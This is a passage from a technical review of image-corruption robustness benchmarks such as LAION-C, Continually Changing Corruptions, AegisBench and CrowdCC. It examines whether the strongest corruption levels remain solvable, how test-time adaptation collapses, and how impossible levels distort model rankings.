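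Neither people nor ordinary models come near 100% accuracy on most of these distortions, so the designers checked whether the images still contained enough information to identify the object. They took ViT-Huge, a large vision transformer already trained on two billion web images and on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on over 336,000 distorted images, spread evenly over the 16 classes. These images came from ImageNet's training set, while those in LAION-C come from its validation set.

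| Distortion | Level 5 before | Level 1 after | Level 2 after | Level 3 after | Level 4 after | Level 5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 14.7% | 96.3% | 93.0% | 88.7% | 69.6% | 47.7% |
| Vertical Lines | 19.4% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 47.1% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 95.4% | 94.2% | 93.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 56.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 92.5% |
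| Geometric Shapes | 6.3% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 93.6% | 85.9% | 73.7% |
| Stickers | 8.1% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 63.7% | 31.8% | 14.3% |

Several of these per-level scores, especially those for Geometric Shapes and Stickers before fine-tuning, do not average to the overall scores *LAION-C* gives for the same model, so the two sets of figures should not be combined.

A low score can be misleading, as the results on Vertical Lines show. At level 5, training on the corruption raised ViT-Huge's accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the Bayes error is at most 10%, and at least 70.6 points of the original model's error were excess. People had outperformed all the untuned models at this level, which already suggested that the images contained information the networks weren't using.

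Mosaic at level 5 is harder but also solvable. If the pictures are 224 pixels wide, tiles of 28 pixels form an 8-by-8 grid, and each tile keeps only the average colour of the area it covers. The tuned model still classified 47.7% of these pictures correctly, so the Bayes error is at most 52.3%, compared with an error of 93.75% for guessing.

On Stickers at level 5, the tuned model reached 14.3%, about 8 points above chance. With 4,368 test pictures at each level, the standard error of the score from random guessing is about 0.4 points, so the model found some signal. But this only shows that the Bayes error is at most 85.7%, which is too weak a bound to count the task as solvable. The tuned scores for Stickers average 61% across levels, so the average alone would not have revealed this problem.

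At level 5, the stickers hide about 92% of the object and the shapes in Geometric Shapes hide about 93%, yet the tuned model scored 73.7% on Geometric Shapes. The kind of covering must therefore matter as well as the amount. A flat star is presumably easy to tell apart from a photograph, whereas a sticker is itself a piece of a photograph, so the model has to work out which pieces to ignore. Some of GPT-4o's errors fit this explanation, since it tended to name what was on the stickers. More training might teach a model to separate the pieces, or the few uncovered parts of the object might be too small for any model to recognise.

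The amount of training data could also limit accuracy. If the designers divided their images evenly among the 30 combinations of distortion and level, each combination had about 11,200 images, or 700 per class, and stronger corruption generally requires more data. *LAION-C* says that Stickers and Mosaic may be too difficult at the highest levels, though more careful fine-tuning might raise the scores. Repeating the training with two and four times as many images would help test this. If accuracy kept rising, the original data had been insufficient, whereas a plateau would make it more likely that the corruption had removed necessary information, although a different network might still do better.

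*LAION-C* describes the tuned scores as an upper bound that no normal model can be expected to exceed. However, one model's accuracy is a lower bound on what the best possible classifier can achieve. The claim makes more sense as a forecast for models that have never seen the distortions, but ViT-Large, a smaller vision transformer, scored 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard without training on them, higher than the tuned ViT-Huge's 97.8%.

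### Recognising the object or its surroundings

A model can sometimes classify a picture without recognising anything in the object itself. If stickers hide a fish but leave some blue water around it, "fish" and "boat" are better guesses than "chair". *LAION-C* warns that the tuned model probably uses such features, which people would not rely on, and suggests that untuned models already use the background on Stickers. Models and people fail on different images, and their errors agree by at most about 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is consistent with models using the background, but it does not show which features they use.

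Using the background doesn't affect the proof of solvability, because the Bayes error depends on all the information in the image that helps to predict the label. It is also fair to the models in one sense, since they all get the same backgrounds. Using the surroundings is often sensible too. For example, a driver who sees a dim shape on a foggy road is right to suspect a car.

LAION-C is meant to measure how well models recognise objects despite unexpected distortions. If only the background is legible at level 5, the benchmark ranks models by how well they guess objects from their surroundings. That skill can fail outside ImageNet, for example with a boat in a car park. The relevant limit for this purpose is the lowest error that a classifier could reach from the object alone. This object-only error can be much higher than the ordinary Bayes error, and the fine-tuning test gives no upper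 bound on it.

A control experiment could test whether the tuned model relied on the background or on the visible parts of the object. Researchers would cover the object completely in otherwise undamaged pictures, train a model on the backgrounds, and measure its accuracy on new ones. If that model also scored about 74%, the result for Geometric Shapes at level 5 would not be evidence that the object was still recognisable. If it scored near chance, the tuned model must have used the visible parts of the object.

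*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) used controls of this kind in a different task, identifying which AI image generator made a picture. All four generators received the same prompts, so a picture's subject could not reveal its source. A ResNet-50 trained on the task identified the generator of every test picture. People choosing between two generators were right only 62.61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a one-sentence hint about what to look for raised this to 71.64%.

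Peng and colleagues then trained and tested the network on corrupted pictures. With noise at a blending weight of 0.8, it scored 97.99%. When they shrank the pictures to 2 by 2 pixels, it scored 84.74%, where guessing would score 25%. Four pixels contain only 12 colour values, which would hardly be enough to tell cats from dogs but are evidently enough to reveal a generator's typical colours and brightness. Whether a corruption makes a task unsolvable can therefore depend on the task, even when the pictures are the same.

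Peng and colleagues trained separate networks on partial versions of the uncorrupted pictures to find out which cues were sufficient. The network trained only on object outlines scored 59.50%, the one trained only on estimated distances from the camera scored 87.72%, and the one trained only on surface colours with the lighting removed scored 99.75%. Applying this method to LAION-C would mean comparing networks trained on the object alone, the background alone and the whole picture at each level of distortion.

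## Adaptation experiments at controlled levels of difficulty

A corruption-trained model learns from labelled corrupted images, but a deployed model normally gets images without labels. In test-time adaptation, the model updates itself using the unlabelled images it is classifying. By the two-problem argument, unlabelled images alone cannot determine the correct labels, so these methods have to build on what the model already does well. They can therefore fail when the corruption is strong, and one benchmark keeps difficulty constant to study this.

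### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. Such a layer takes an internal feature $z$, subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Normally $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed values from the training images, and they no longer fit when the test images are corrupted. For example, halving a picture's contrast roughly halves the spread of a feature that responds to edges, so dividing by the old $\sigma$ leaves the feature too weak for the later layers. The first step of adaptation restores the feature's usual range by replacing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with the mean and standard deviation over a batch of test images, often 64. Schneider and colleagues improved ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C this way.

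This step does not use the network's predictions. If the statistics come only from the current batch, nothing carries over between batches, so errors cannot build up.

### Minimising entropy

The second step adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Tent, a method from 2020, computes the entropy of the predicted class probabilities for each batch and moves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers it. The entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class, so each update makes the network more confident. The idea came from the observation that more confident predictions are more often right.

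With two classes, the effect of a step is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the network's score for "dog" over "cat", so that the probability of "dog" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. If $H$ is the entropy, computed with natural logarithms, then

$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -s\,p(1-p).$$

Lowering the entropy means raising $s$ if it is positive and lowering it if it is negative. The step raises the probability of whichever class the network already rates as more likely, without using the correct label. If the network gives a picture of a cat a 60% probability of being a dog, the step increases that probability.

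All images share the same scales and shifts, so each image in a batch affects how the network treats the others. If the network is right about most of them, the update strengthens features that separate the classes correctly, which can also fix some of its mistakes. If it is mostly wrong, and wrong in similar ways, the update strengthens misleading features. On the next batch, the network makes more mistakes of the same kind with more confidence, which push it further in the same direction. It can end up giving every image the same answer with complete confidence, which brings the entropy to zero. Heavy noise can bring a network close to this state before any adaptation, as it did with the ordinary networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested.

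However, adaptation can improve accuracy even when the individual predictions are wrong. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) used Tent to adapt a network to ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3. The network initially classified about 45% of these images correctly, and adaptation raised its accuracy on held-out images by 12.4 points. When they adapted it only to images it had initially misclassified, accuracy still rose by 10.5 points. It rose by 7.9 points even when they used only images whose correct class was not among the network's top ten guesses.

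Press and colleagues explain this through the network's internal features, which entropy minimisation pulls into tighter clusters. An image of a wolf that the network misclassifies as a dog may still lie near other wolf images, so keeping that group together can help. At first the clusters stay close to the training images of the same classes, and accuracy rises. After many more steps they drift away from the training images, and accuracy falls even though the clusters usually keep getting tighter. Entropy minimisation therefore seems to need features that already group images roughly by class. A network with 45% accuracy evidently has such features, but one near chance may not.

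*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reproduced the rise and fall with two classes of points in a plane. Its corruption rotates the points slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. With moderate noise, Tent finds a good boundary and keeps it. With stronger noise, it finds a good boundary but then moves past it and starts to rely on the noisy direction, where large values produce confident answers.

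### Continually Changing Corruptions

Researchers had mostly tested adaptation on ImageNet-C in one of two ways. Some adapted a fresh copy of the network to each of the 75 altered test sets, which gives errors little time to build up. Others joined the 15 corruptions at severity 5 into a single stream of 750,000 images, whose difficulty jumps whenever the corruption changes. If accuracy falls when the corruption changes from brightness to impulse noise, the network may be deteriorating, or the new images may be harder. Results also depended on the order of the corruptions. One method averaged 12.4% over ten orders, with a spread of 7.7 points.

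Press and colleagues designed Continually Changing Corruptions, or CCC, to remove this variation. Each image gets two ImageNet-C corruptions, one after the other, and the benchmark gradually weakens one while strengthening the other. Severities run from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, which gives 21 levels. To measure the difficulty of each combination of corruptions and severities, Press and colleagues applied it to 5,000 ImageNet validation images and recorded the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, their reference model. With 210 ordered pairs of corruptions and 441 severity combinations per pair, there were 92,610 settings, so the network classified more than 463 million images.

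A stream follows a path through these settings. From one setting to the next, either the first corruption weakens by 0.25 or the second strengthens by 0.25. Once the first corruption has disappeared, a third begins to replace the second. An algorithm chooses the path on which the reference model's average accuracy is closest to a target of 34%, 17% or 2%. The stream stays at each setting for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, randomly cropped and flipped for variety. Combining the three difficulty levels with three speeds and three orders of corruptions gives 27 streams of 7.5 million images each.

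The next table shows how a ResNet-50 did with some of the methods available in 2023. The first column of scores is for the older stream of 15 corruptions, and the others are for CCC. Chance accuracy is 0.1%.

| Method | Older stream | 34% stream | 17% stream | 2% stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Updated normalisation | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
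| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA minimises entropy but skips uncertain predictions and those that resemble its average past prediction. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. CoTTA learns from the averaged predictions of a second copy of the network and restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. RDumb is ETA, but it resets all the weights to their original values every 1,000 batches.

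Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy below that of the unadapted network. By this standard, Tent collapsed on every stream, while CoTTA and ETA collapsed only on CCC. The effect of difficulty is clearest for ETA, which gained 7 points on the 34% stream but fell almost to chance on the 17% stream of the same length. On the older stream alone, ETA would have ranked second. EATA did not collapse with a ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5% on the 17% stream, below the unadapted transformer's 42.0%.

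Resetting works because the network adapts faster than it collapses. On four other corruptions, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A reset every 64,000 images therefore causes only a short period of poor predictions. On the hardest stream, though, updating the normalisation, which uses no predictions, accounts for 5.3 of the 8.1 points that RDumb gained over the unadapted network.

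### Resetting since 2023

RDumb resets the network on a fixed schedule, whereas *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets it only when its predictions change abruptly. The best version tracks the entropy of the predictions and restores the original weights when the entropy is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its running average. On one-million-image versions of the 17% stream, it averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for RDumb. The gain was 5.7 points when the corruption changed fastest and 0.5 points when it changed slowest. Mishra chose the threshold on the same benchmark, but the two other thresholds tested also beat RDumb. The method was not tested on the 2% stream.

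*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) introduces ASR, a method that resets part of a network when its predictions become skewed, a sign of collapse. ASR averages the network's class scores over a batch, converts the averages to probabilities, and measures how concentrated these are on a few classes. A healthy network can be confident about each image while its batch average stays spread out. When the concentration rises above its running average, ASR resets the layers nearest the output, and resets more of them if the rise is larger. The earlier layers keep what they have learned, because mistaken labels tend to damage the last layers first.

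On the 2% stream, a ResNet-50 reached 22.2% accuracy with ASR, compared with 1.3% without adaptation. ASR was added to ROID, a newer adaptation method that scored 12.5% alone and 15.4% with periodic resets. In an ablation on one version of each stream, accuracy on the hardest stream fell from 21.4% to 17.2% when resets came at fixed intervals, and to 16.0% when each reset restored every layer. Since 2023, the best ResNet-50 score has more than doubled on the 2% stream but has risen by only about 2 points on the 34% stream.

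A later paper, *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), gives reason for caution about these numbers. It reran ROID with ASR on its own copy of the hardest stream and got 15.4%, about 7 points less than Lim and colleagues. Its scores on that stream varied between versions with a standard deviation of over 9 points, so only comparisons on identical images mean much. With a vision transformer, adding ASR raised ROID's score from 14.3% to 28.1% in Lim and colleagues' experiments but lowered it from 24.0% to 16.0% in the rerun. The rerun does not isolate a cause, but part of the explanation may be that its streams had 50,000 images each instead of 7.5 million, which gives a network without resets less time to collapse.

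### Whether the 2% stream is nearly impossible

The 2% target describes the accuracy of one ResNet-50 without adaptation, so it does not show that the images are close to unrecognisable, even in a task with 1,000 classes. Press and colleagues also tested eight other networks. Without adaptation, the nine networks' accuracy ranged from 0.8% to 24.3% on the hardest stream and from 12.2% to 47.8% on the 17% stream. With EATA, one of them reached 36.3% on the hardest stream.

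At any moment an adapted network is an ordinary classifier, so the Bayes error of the images it is classifying can be no higher than its own error rate. Averaged over the hardest stream, the Bayes error is at most about 64%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. The reference model gets 98.5% of the images wrong, so at least about 35 points of its error are excess. The other 64 points could be excess or unavoidable.

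The hardest stream contains some easier images, so a network's average accuracy could come from a mixture of easy and impossible ones. Each path in the stream has 41 stops, which is possible only if the first corruption starts at severity 5 and the second ends there. The images at both ends of a path have just one corruption, and the reference model averages 18.0% on single corruptions at severity 5. Those two stops would contribute about 0.9 points to the model's 1.5% average on the stream, so its accuracy on images with two corruptions is probably below 1%. Even perfect accuracy at both ends would add less than 5 points to a network's average, so a network that averages 36.3% must correctly classify at least 33% of the images with two corruptions.

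Some settings along the paths could still be impossible. A model trained on the corruptions could help find them, but neither Press and colleagues nor the three 2026 papers on CCC report one. Corti and colleagues came closest, training small networks on labelled mixtures of ImageNet-C corruptions, though not on CCC's paths. Researchers could corrupt ImageNet's training images with the corruption pairs and severities used in CCC, train a network on them, and report its accuracy at each setting.

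CCC is still suitable for its original purpose of detecting collapse. That requires a difficulty that stays roughly constant over time, and Press and colleagues found that the accuracy of unadapted vision transformers was also stable on it. But the 2% depends on the reference model, so it isn't a property of the images alone. A stronger reference model would have required stronger corruptions to reach the same target, possibly stronger than the available severities.

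### Noise strength and the size of the damaged region

CCC varies the strength of a corruption but always applies it to the whole picture. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied strength and area separately. The researchers added impulse noise at levels from 1 to 10 to regions of different sizes in CIFAR-10 pictures, and adapted a network with Tent. As the noise grew stronger, the error barely changed when the region was small but rose steeply when it was large, and with large regions Tent sometimes collapsed at high noise levels.

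The experiment illustrates two theorems about when a learner can classify an image from outside the range of its training data. Both assume that an image depends on hidden variables of two kinds: some determine the class, and others, such as the lighting or background, change between training and testing. If the change can affect every pixel, the theorem requires it to be small:

$$\text{size of the change} \leq \frac{D}{2J}.$$

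$D$ is the distance from images of the correct class to the nearest images of another class, measured at the edge of the training range, and $J$ is the maximum rate at which an image can change as the hidden variables change. If $D = 10$ and $J = 2$, the theorem allows the hidden variables to change by up to 2.5, which moves the image by at most 5, or half the distance to the other class. If the change affects only some pixels, it can be any size, as long as the untouched pixels determine the class and depend on one another strongly enough for the learner to find them. Damage to the top stroke of a 7 can violate this condition, because the remaining pixels may look like a 1.

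The curves for Tent fit this pattern, but there is a simpler explanation, which is that the noise may destroy information about the class. Both theorems concern whether a shift is identifiable, and they rule out this loss by assuming that the hidden variables can be recovered exactly from the image. Real impulse noise overwrites pixels. A small noisy patch leaves most of the object visible at any noise level, but strong noise over a large region may remove information that any classifier would need. The error would then rise steeply with noise even for a learner with unlimited labelled examples. Training a network on labelled pictures with the same noise and region sizes would help to separate the two explanations.

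Kong and colleagues avoid this problem in a separate test on artificial data, where they can generate images without losing information. The method based on their theory was right in 69% to 78% of runs when the change affected every dimension and in 70% to 76% when it affected only some. Each figure comes from 50 runs and has a standard error of about 6 points, so the test does not reveal a difference between the two kinds of change.

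### Two methods that converge at severity 5

The same question comes up in continual learning, where a network learns new classes in stages and has to retain the old ones. *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* (Kundargi, Thopalli and Gokhale, 2026) adds a method called SACK to iCaRL, which keeps some old examples for later training. SACK compares descriptions of the new classes with concepts the network already represents, and at first trains more often on the classes that match best. On undamaged images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes learned ten at a time, SACK raised iCaRL's final accuracy from 49.4% to 50.5%.

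Kundargi and colleagues then tested both versions on pictures with reduced contrast, frost or JPEG compression. At severities 1 and 3, SACK was often 3 to 5 points ahead. At severity 5, the two versions performed almost the same, which they attribute to the sharp loss of visual signal. If the pictures no longer contain enough information to tell the classes apart, a better training order cannot help.

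But the two networks share a design, a set of training classes and most of their training procedure, and SACK changes only how often each class comes up. Both could depend on features that strong frost disrupts, even if the frosted pictures still contain enough information to classify them. The specialist networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained did well on noise that left similar networks near chance, so a shared failure is weak evidence that information has been lost. If the two curves meet well above the 1% chance level, their convergence is not a simple floor effect.

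Training iCaRL on labelled pictures at severity 5 would be the more informative control, but updating the normalisation statistics of both networks would take much less work. If accuracy rose sharply, the pictures must have contained information that neither network was using. If it stayed low, both explanations would remain possible.

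## How benchmark designers choose corruption strength

Two methods that score the same at severity 5 may be well apart at severity 3, so the result of a comparison depends on which strengths the designers picked. They have set them in five main ways:

| Basis for the levels | What it holds constant | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by eye | the settings of the corruption | how hard the images are for people or models |
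| A reference model's accuracy | the average accuracy of that model | how hard the images are for other models |
| Human thresholds | the accuracy of the people tested, under the same viewing conditions | information that models can use and people cannot |
| An image statistic, such as contrast | the average of that statistic | every other change to the image |
| A physical quantity, such as exposure | the amount of light or haze | camera noise, the size of objects, and difficulty |

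None of these fixes the Bayes error, so designers who want solvable levels have to check for that separately.

### Judgement by eye

Hendrycks and Dietterich did not describe a procedure for choosing the five severities of ImageNet-C, and later users have had to decide which ones to trust. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of deleting a concept, such as the presence of noise, from a vision model's internal representation of an image. It leaves out severity 5 for every corruption because it "often obscures the target object, rendering classification impractical". The paper supports this choice with example images with fog, frost and Gaussian noise, and a chart showing that the image model CLIP loses the most accuracy at severity 5.

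CLIP's loss could be excess error, though, and measured accuracy suggests that much of severity 5 is solvable. With RDumb, the ResNet-50 that Press and colleagues tested averaged 46.5% on the 15 standard corruptions at severity 5, so the average Bayes error across those corruptions is at most 53.5%. Zaigrajew and colleagues use only ten classes, which should make the task easier. A few corruptions could still be unsolvable despite this average, so some exclusions may be right, but fog and impulse noise need separate decisions. Training a model on each corruption at severity 5 would show which ones to drop.

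Leaving out severity 5 also did not get rid of the floor effect. Zaigrajew and colleagues measure how much of the lost accuracy a method restores:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{steered}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

$A_{\text{steered}}$ is the accuracy on corrupted images after the method deletes the concept. A score of 0 means full recovery and 1 means none. With shot noise at severity 4, 15 of the 16 methods listed for one vision model scored between 0.93 and 1.1, and the other scored 1.6, which is worse than doing nothing. The noise may have left little to recover, or these methods may be too crude, since each deletes a single direction from the representation.

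### Reference models and human observers

Setting corruption strength with a reference model rather than by judgement makes the choice reproducible, but the measured difficulty is specific to that model, as the wide range of scores on the hardest stream of Continually Changing Corruptions showed. Choosing settings on which one model fails may also disadvantage networks that share its weaknesses.

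A model trained on the corruption can serve as the reference instead. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, use such models to test whether two corruptions measure the same ability. They train one network on each corruption and a third on clean images only, then divide each network's accuracy on a corruption by its accuracy on clean images. Suppose this ratio on blurred images is 0.4 for the network trained only on clean images, 0.8 for the one trained on blur and 0.6 for the one trained on noise. Training on noise then gives half the benefit of training on blur. The overlap score averages this fraction with the corresponding one for noisy images. If a corruption is unsolvable, even the network trained on it gains almost nothing, so the calculation divides by roughly zero.

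Human observers can check that a shift is reasonable as well as set its strength. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests networks on kinds of object that were missing from their training data, such as new breeds of dog. The researchers showed people pictures of the training kinds in two unnamed groups and asked them to sort pictures of the missing kinds into the same groups. People did only slightly worse on these than on new pictures of the training kinds, and on two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. Standard networks lost more than 30% of their accuracy in most cases.

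This check is relevant to identifiability because the annotators, like the networks, got labelled examples only from the source. However, the annotators had an easier task, since they had seen many dogs before and chose between two groups, while the networks chose among 13 to 30.

### Image statistics and physical quantities

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests software that looks for missing people in drone pictures. It uses 101 high-altitude test pictures of wilderness from HERIDAL and 862 test frames from SARD's videos of staged rescues. Nine corruptions imitate floods, fires, storms and dust at three levels each. For eight of them, the designers chose an image statistic and checked on 20 pictures that its average changes in the right direction from level to level. They found no usable statistic for the ninth, rain, because the streaks add edges while the accompanying blur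 removes them.

Smoke and dust have the same statistic, the overall contrast of the picture, and the same optical model. Each pixel becomes

$$I = tJ + (1-t)A,$$

where $J$ is the original pixel, $A$ is the colour of the haze and $t$ is the fraction of light that gets through from the scene. At level 3 the contrast is 0.0475 for smoke and 0.0489 for dust. Yet a detector called YOLOv11 had a recall (the share of people it found) of 0.391 on SARD's smoky pictures and 0.058 on the dusty ones.

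Optical depth doesn't explain the difference either. Computed as $-\ln t$ from the average $t$, it is nearly the same for smoke (1.39) and dust (1.43), but dust reduced recall more in all 18 comparisons across detectors, levels and datasets. The simulated dust is brown, patchy and grainy, while the smoke is grey and smooth, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test which of these properties causes the larger drop.

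Physical units help users compare a level with their own conditions. The low-light corruption removes 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops of exposure at levels 1, 2 and 3. Each stop halves the light, so level 3 leaves 4.5% of it. But the designers also had to choose how much camera noise to add, and they increased it at every level, so the number of stops describes only part of the change to the picture. If the noise settings use the same scale as the light, a white surface is about 33 times as bright as the constant part of the noise at level 1, 7 times at level 2 and 1.6 times at level 3. Between levels 1 and 3, the light falls by a factor of 7 and this ratio by a factor of 20.

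*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) combines several approaches in a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, with 23 corruptions at three levels. Low light and video compression use standard technical settings. For rain and snow, statistics such as contrast and colour saturation must stay between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real bad-weather photographs.

Hasan and Peng's results show that the same level is not equally hard for different corruptions, and they do not claim that it is. Blurring the distant part of the crowd raised the counting error by an average of 17.7% at the lightest level and 181.9% at the strongest, across 26 models and four datasets. The average increase over all three levels was 98.8% for this blur and 11.5% for cast shadows. The designers could have chosen darker shadows or a milder blur, so this difference does not show that models handle shadows better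 than blur in general.

### Strength relative to the object

The size of the objects matters too. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set the length of motion blur in proportion to image size, so at level 3 it is 100 pixels on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD. Most people in both collections have bounding boxes between 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels. On HERIDAL the blur is longer than most of the people, and no detector had a recall above 0.003. On SARD, recall was between 0.329 and 0.478. The designers warn against attributing this difference to altitude.

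Hasan and Peng scale six of their corruptions to the typical distance between neighbouring heads in a crowd. At the strongest level, motion blur covers a quarter of that distance, which is about 4 pixels in a typical picture from one dataset and 9 in another.

It also makes the corruption depend on the label, because heads are closer together in dense crowds. One corruption adds distracting objects in proportion to the true number of people. The models in CrowdCC trained on clean pictures, so they could not learn this relationship. A corruption-trained model could learn to count the distracting objects, and its score would overstate how much information the crowd itself still provides.

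### Changes to the correct answer

Seven of CrowdCC's corruptions can remove or hide people, for example by cropping the picture. If a crop leaves 80 of 100 people in view, a model that counts 80 is right, but its error against the original label would be 20. Hasan and Peng therefore remove the missing heads from the labels. The seven corruptions remove a median of 9.4% of the heads, and the most extreme crop removes 80.3%.

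They then divide the average error by the fraction of heads still visible, so an error of 8 people with 80% of the heads visible counts as 10. This assumes that errors grow in proportion to the crowd, but in their results the errors grow more slowly. From the sparsest quarter of pictures to the densest, the error that corruption adds rises from 4.9 to 32.1 people but falls from 8.7% to 4.3% of the crowd. The division therefore probably makes heavy cropping look somewhat harder than it is.

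### A level at which every detector scores zero

At level 3 of low light, all three detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested found nobody in either collection. The next table gives the detectors' recall on SARD, which contains 1,097 people. The last column is for detectors with extra training on darkened pictures.

| Detector | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
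| Faster R-CNN | 0.879 | 0.419 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.121 |
| RT-DETR | 0.888 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.059 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.188 |

A detector reports a person only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, which the designers set using clean images. Lowering the threshold would hardly have helped, because average precision, which measures performance across all thresholds, was at most 0.010 at level 3.

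These zeros can't be used to rank the detectors, because a detector that narrowly missed every person would score the same as one that came nowhere close. The level 1 scores do separate them, with Faster R-CNN well ahead.

The zero recall still matters to someone planning a search, because a detector that misses everyone produces the same output as one that has correctly searched an empty hillside, and the operator gets no sign of the failure. If each person counts as an independent trial, finding none of 1,097 means that the true recall under these conditions is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A rescue team can conclude that it needs another method at that light level, and a light sensor on the drone could warn the operator when the light falls that low.

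The extra training used a darkened copy of every training picture, at level 1 or 2 but never at level 3. It raised recall at level 3 to between 0.059 and 0.188, so pictures that dark must still contain some usable information. The ranking of the detectors also changed. YOLOv11 had been the weakest at level 1 and was now the best at level 3.

None of the detectors trained on level 3, so these scores probably understate how well detectors can do at that level. Across the 24 other corrupted conditions, the training raised average recall by 0.037 for Faster R-CNN but lowered it by 0.019 for YOLOv11 and 0.043 for RT-DETR. On 300 real night pictures, YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people before the training and 4 after it. The simulated darkness may be unrealistic, but the change from rescue scenes to city streets could also explain the low recall, and the designers did not test daytime pictures of the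 same streets.

### How impossible levels distort summary scores

If one model leads another by 10 points at four severities and both score at chance at the fifth, the average lead is 8 points. The better model still ranks first, so a single impossible severity level that affects all comparisons equally does limited harm.

However, the ranking of models can change when some corruptions have more impossible levels than others. Suppose model A leads by 10 points on noise and model B leads by 9 points on blur, at every solvable level. If three of the five noise levels and all five blur levels are solvable, A's lead on noise averages 6 points, and B scores 1.5 points higher on the benchmark. If the average includes only solvable levels, A scores 0.5 points higher.

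ImageNet-C divides a model's error by a baseline's, which pulls scores towards 1 when the Bayes error is high, even at only one severity. Suppose a baseline has errors of 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% at the first four severities and a new model has errors 10 points lower at each. The new model's errors total 170 and the baseline's total 210, a ratio of 0.81. If both models get 99.9% wrong at a fifth severity, the totals become 269.9 and 309.9, and the ratio rises to 0.87.

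Dividing a model's accuracy on corrupted images by its own clean accuracy can even make a weaker model look more robust. Suppose two models both score 6.25% on an impossible level with 16 classes. The one with 90% clean accuracy keeps 6.9% of it, while the one with 60% keeps 10.4%. Something similar happens in CrowdCC without any impossible level. The median rise in error relative to clean pictures is 23.6% for a small network called MCNN and 24.9% for a network called PET, so MCNN looks slightly more robust. But on corrupted pictures from one dataset, MCNN's count is off by 124.5 people on average and PET's by 70.8.

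A corruption carries less weight if some of its levels are impossible and more if it overlaps with others. Laugros and colleagues found that eight of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) overlap the most. ANT, a network trained to resist noise, had a corruption error 21 points lower than a standard ResNet-50 on these eight and 5 points lower on the other seven. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, lowered the error by 15 and 8 points. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ANT's improvement is larger, at 13.5 points to AugMix's 11.7. If the eight counted as a single corruption, AugMix would be ahead, at 8.9 points to 7.0. The eight overlap only in part, so counting them as one goes too far, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the mix of corruptions.

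### Rankings that change with severity

Even if every level is solvable, a ranking at one strength may not hold at the next. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits at ten levels. They trained networks on clean digits and level 1 with more than 20 methods, using 20 combinations of settings and random starting weights for each. For each method, they then picked the three networks that did best at level 4 and averaged their accuracy:

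| Training method | Network | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | small | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | small | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Spectral decoupling | ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |

CAD leads Mixup by 0.9 points at level 4, about as much as CAD's accuracy varies between networks, but trails it by 10.6 points at level 6. With the larger network, spectral decoupling and ordinary training are practically tied at level 4 but 21.7 points apart at level 6. The best scores show that levels 5 and 6 are solvable, so the gaps at level 6 reflect differences between the methods. At level 4, a ceiling effect hides much of the difference. The networks may also rely on different features. Li and colleagues conclude from maps of the image regions two of the networks used that ordinary training favours small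 local details, which noise easily destroys, while CAD makes more use of the overall shape.

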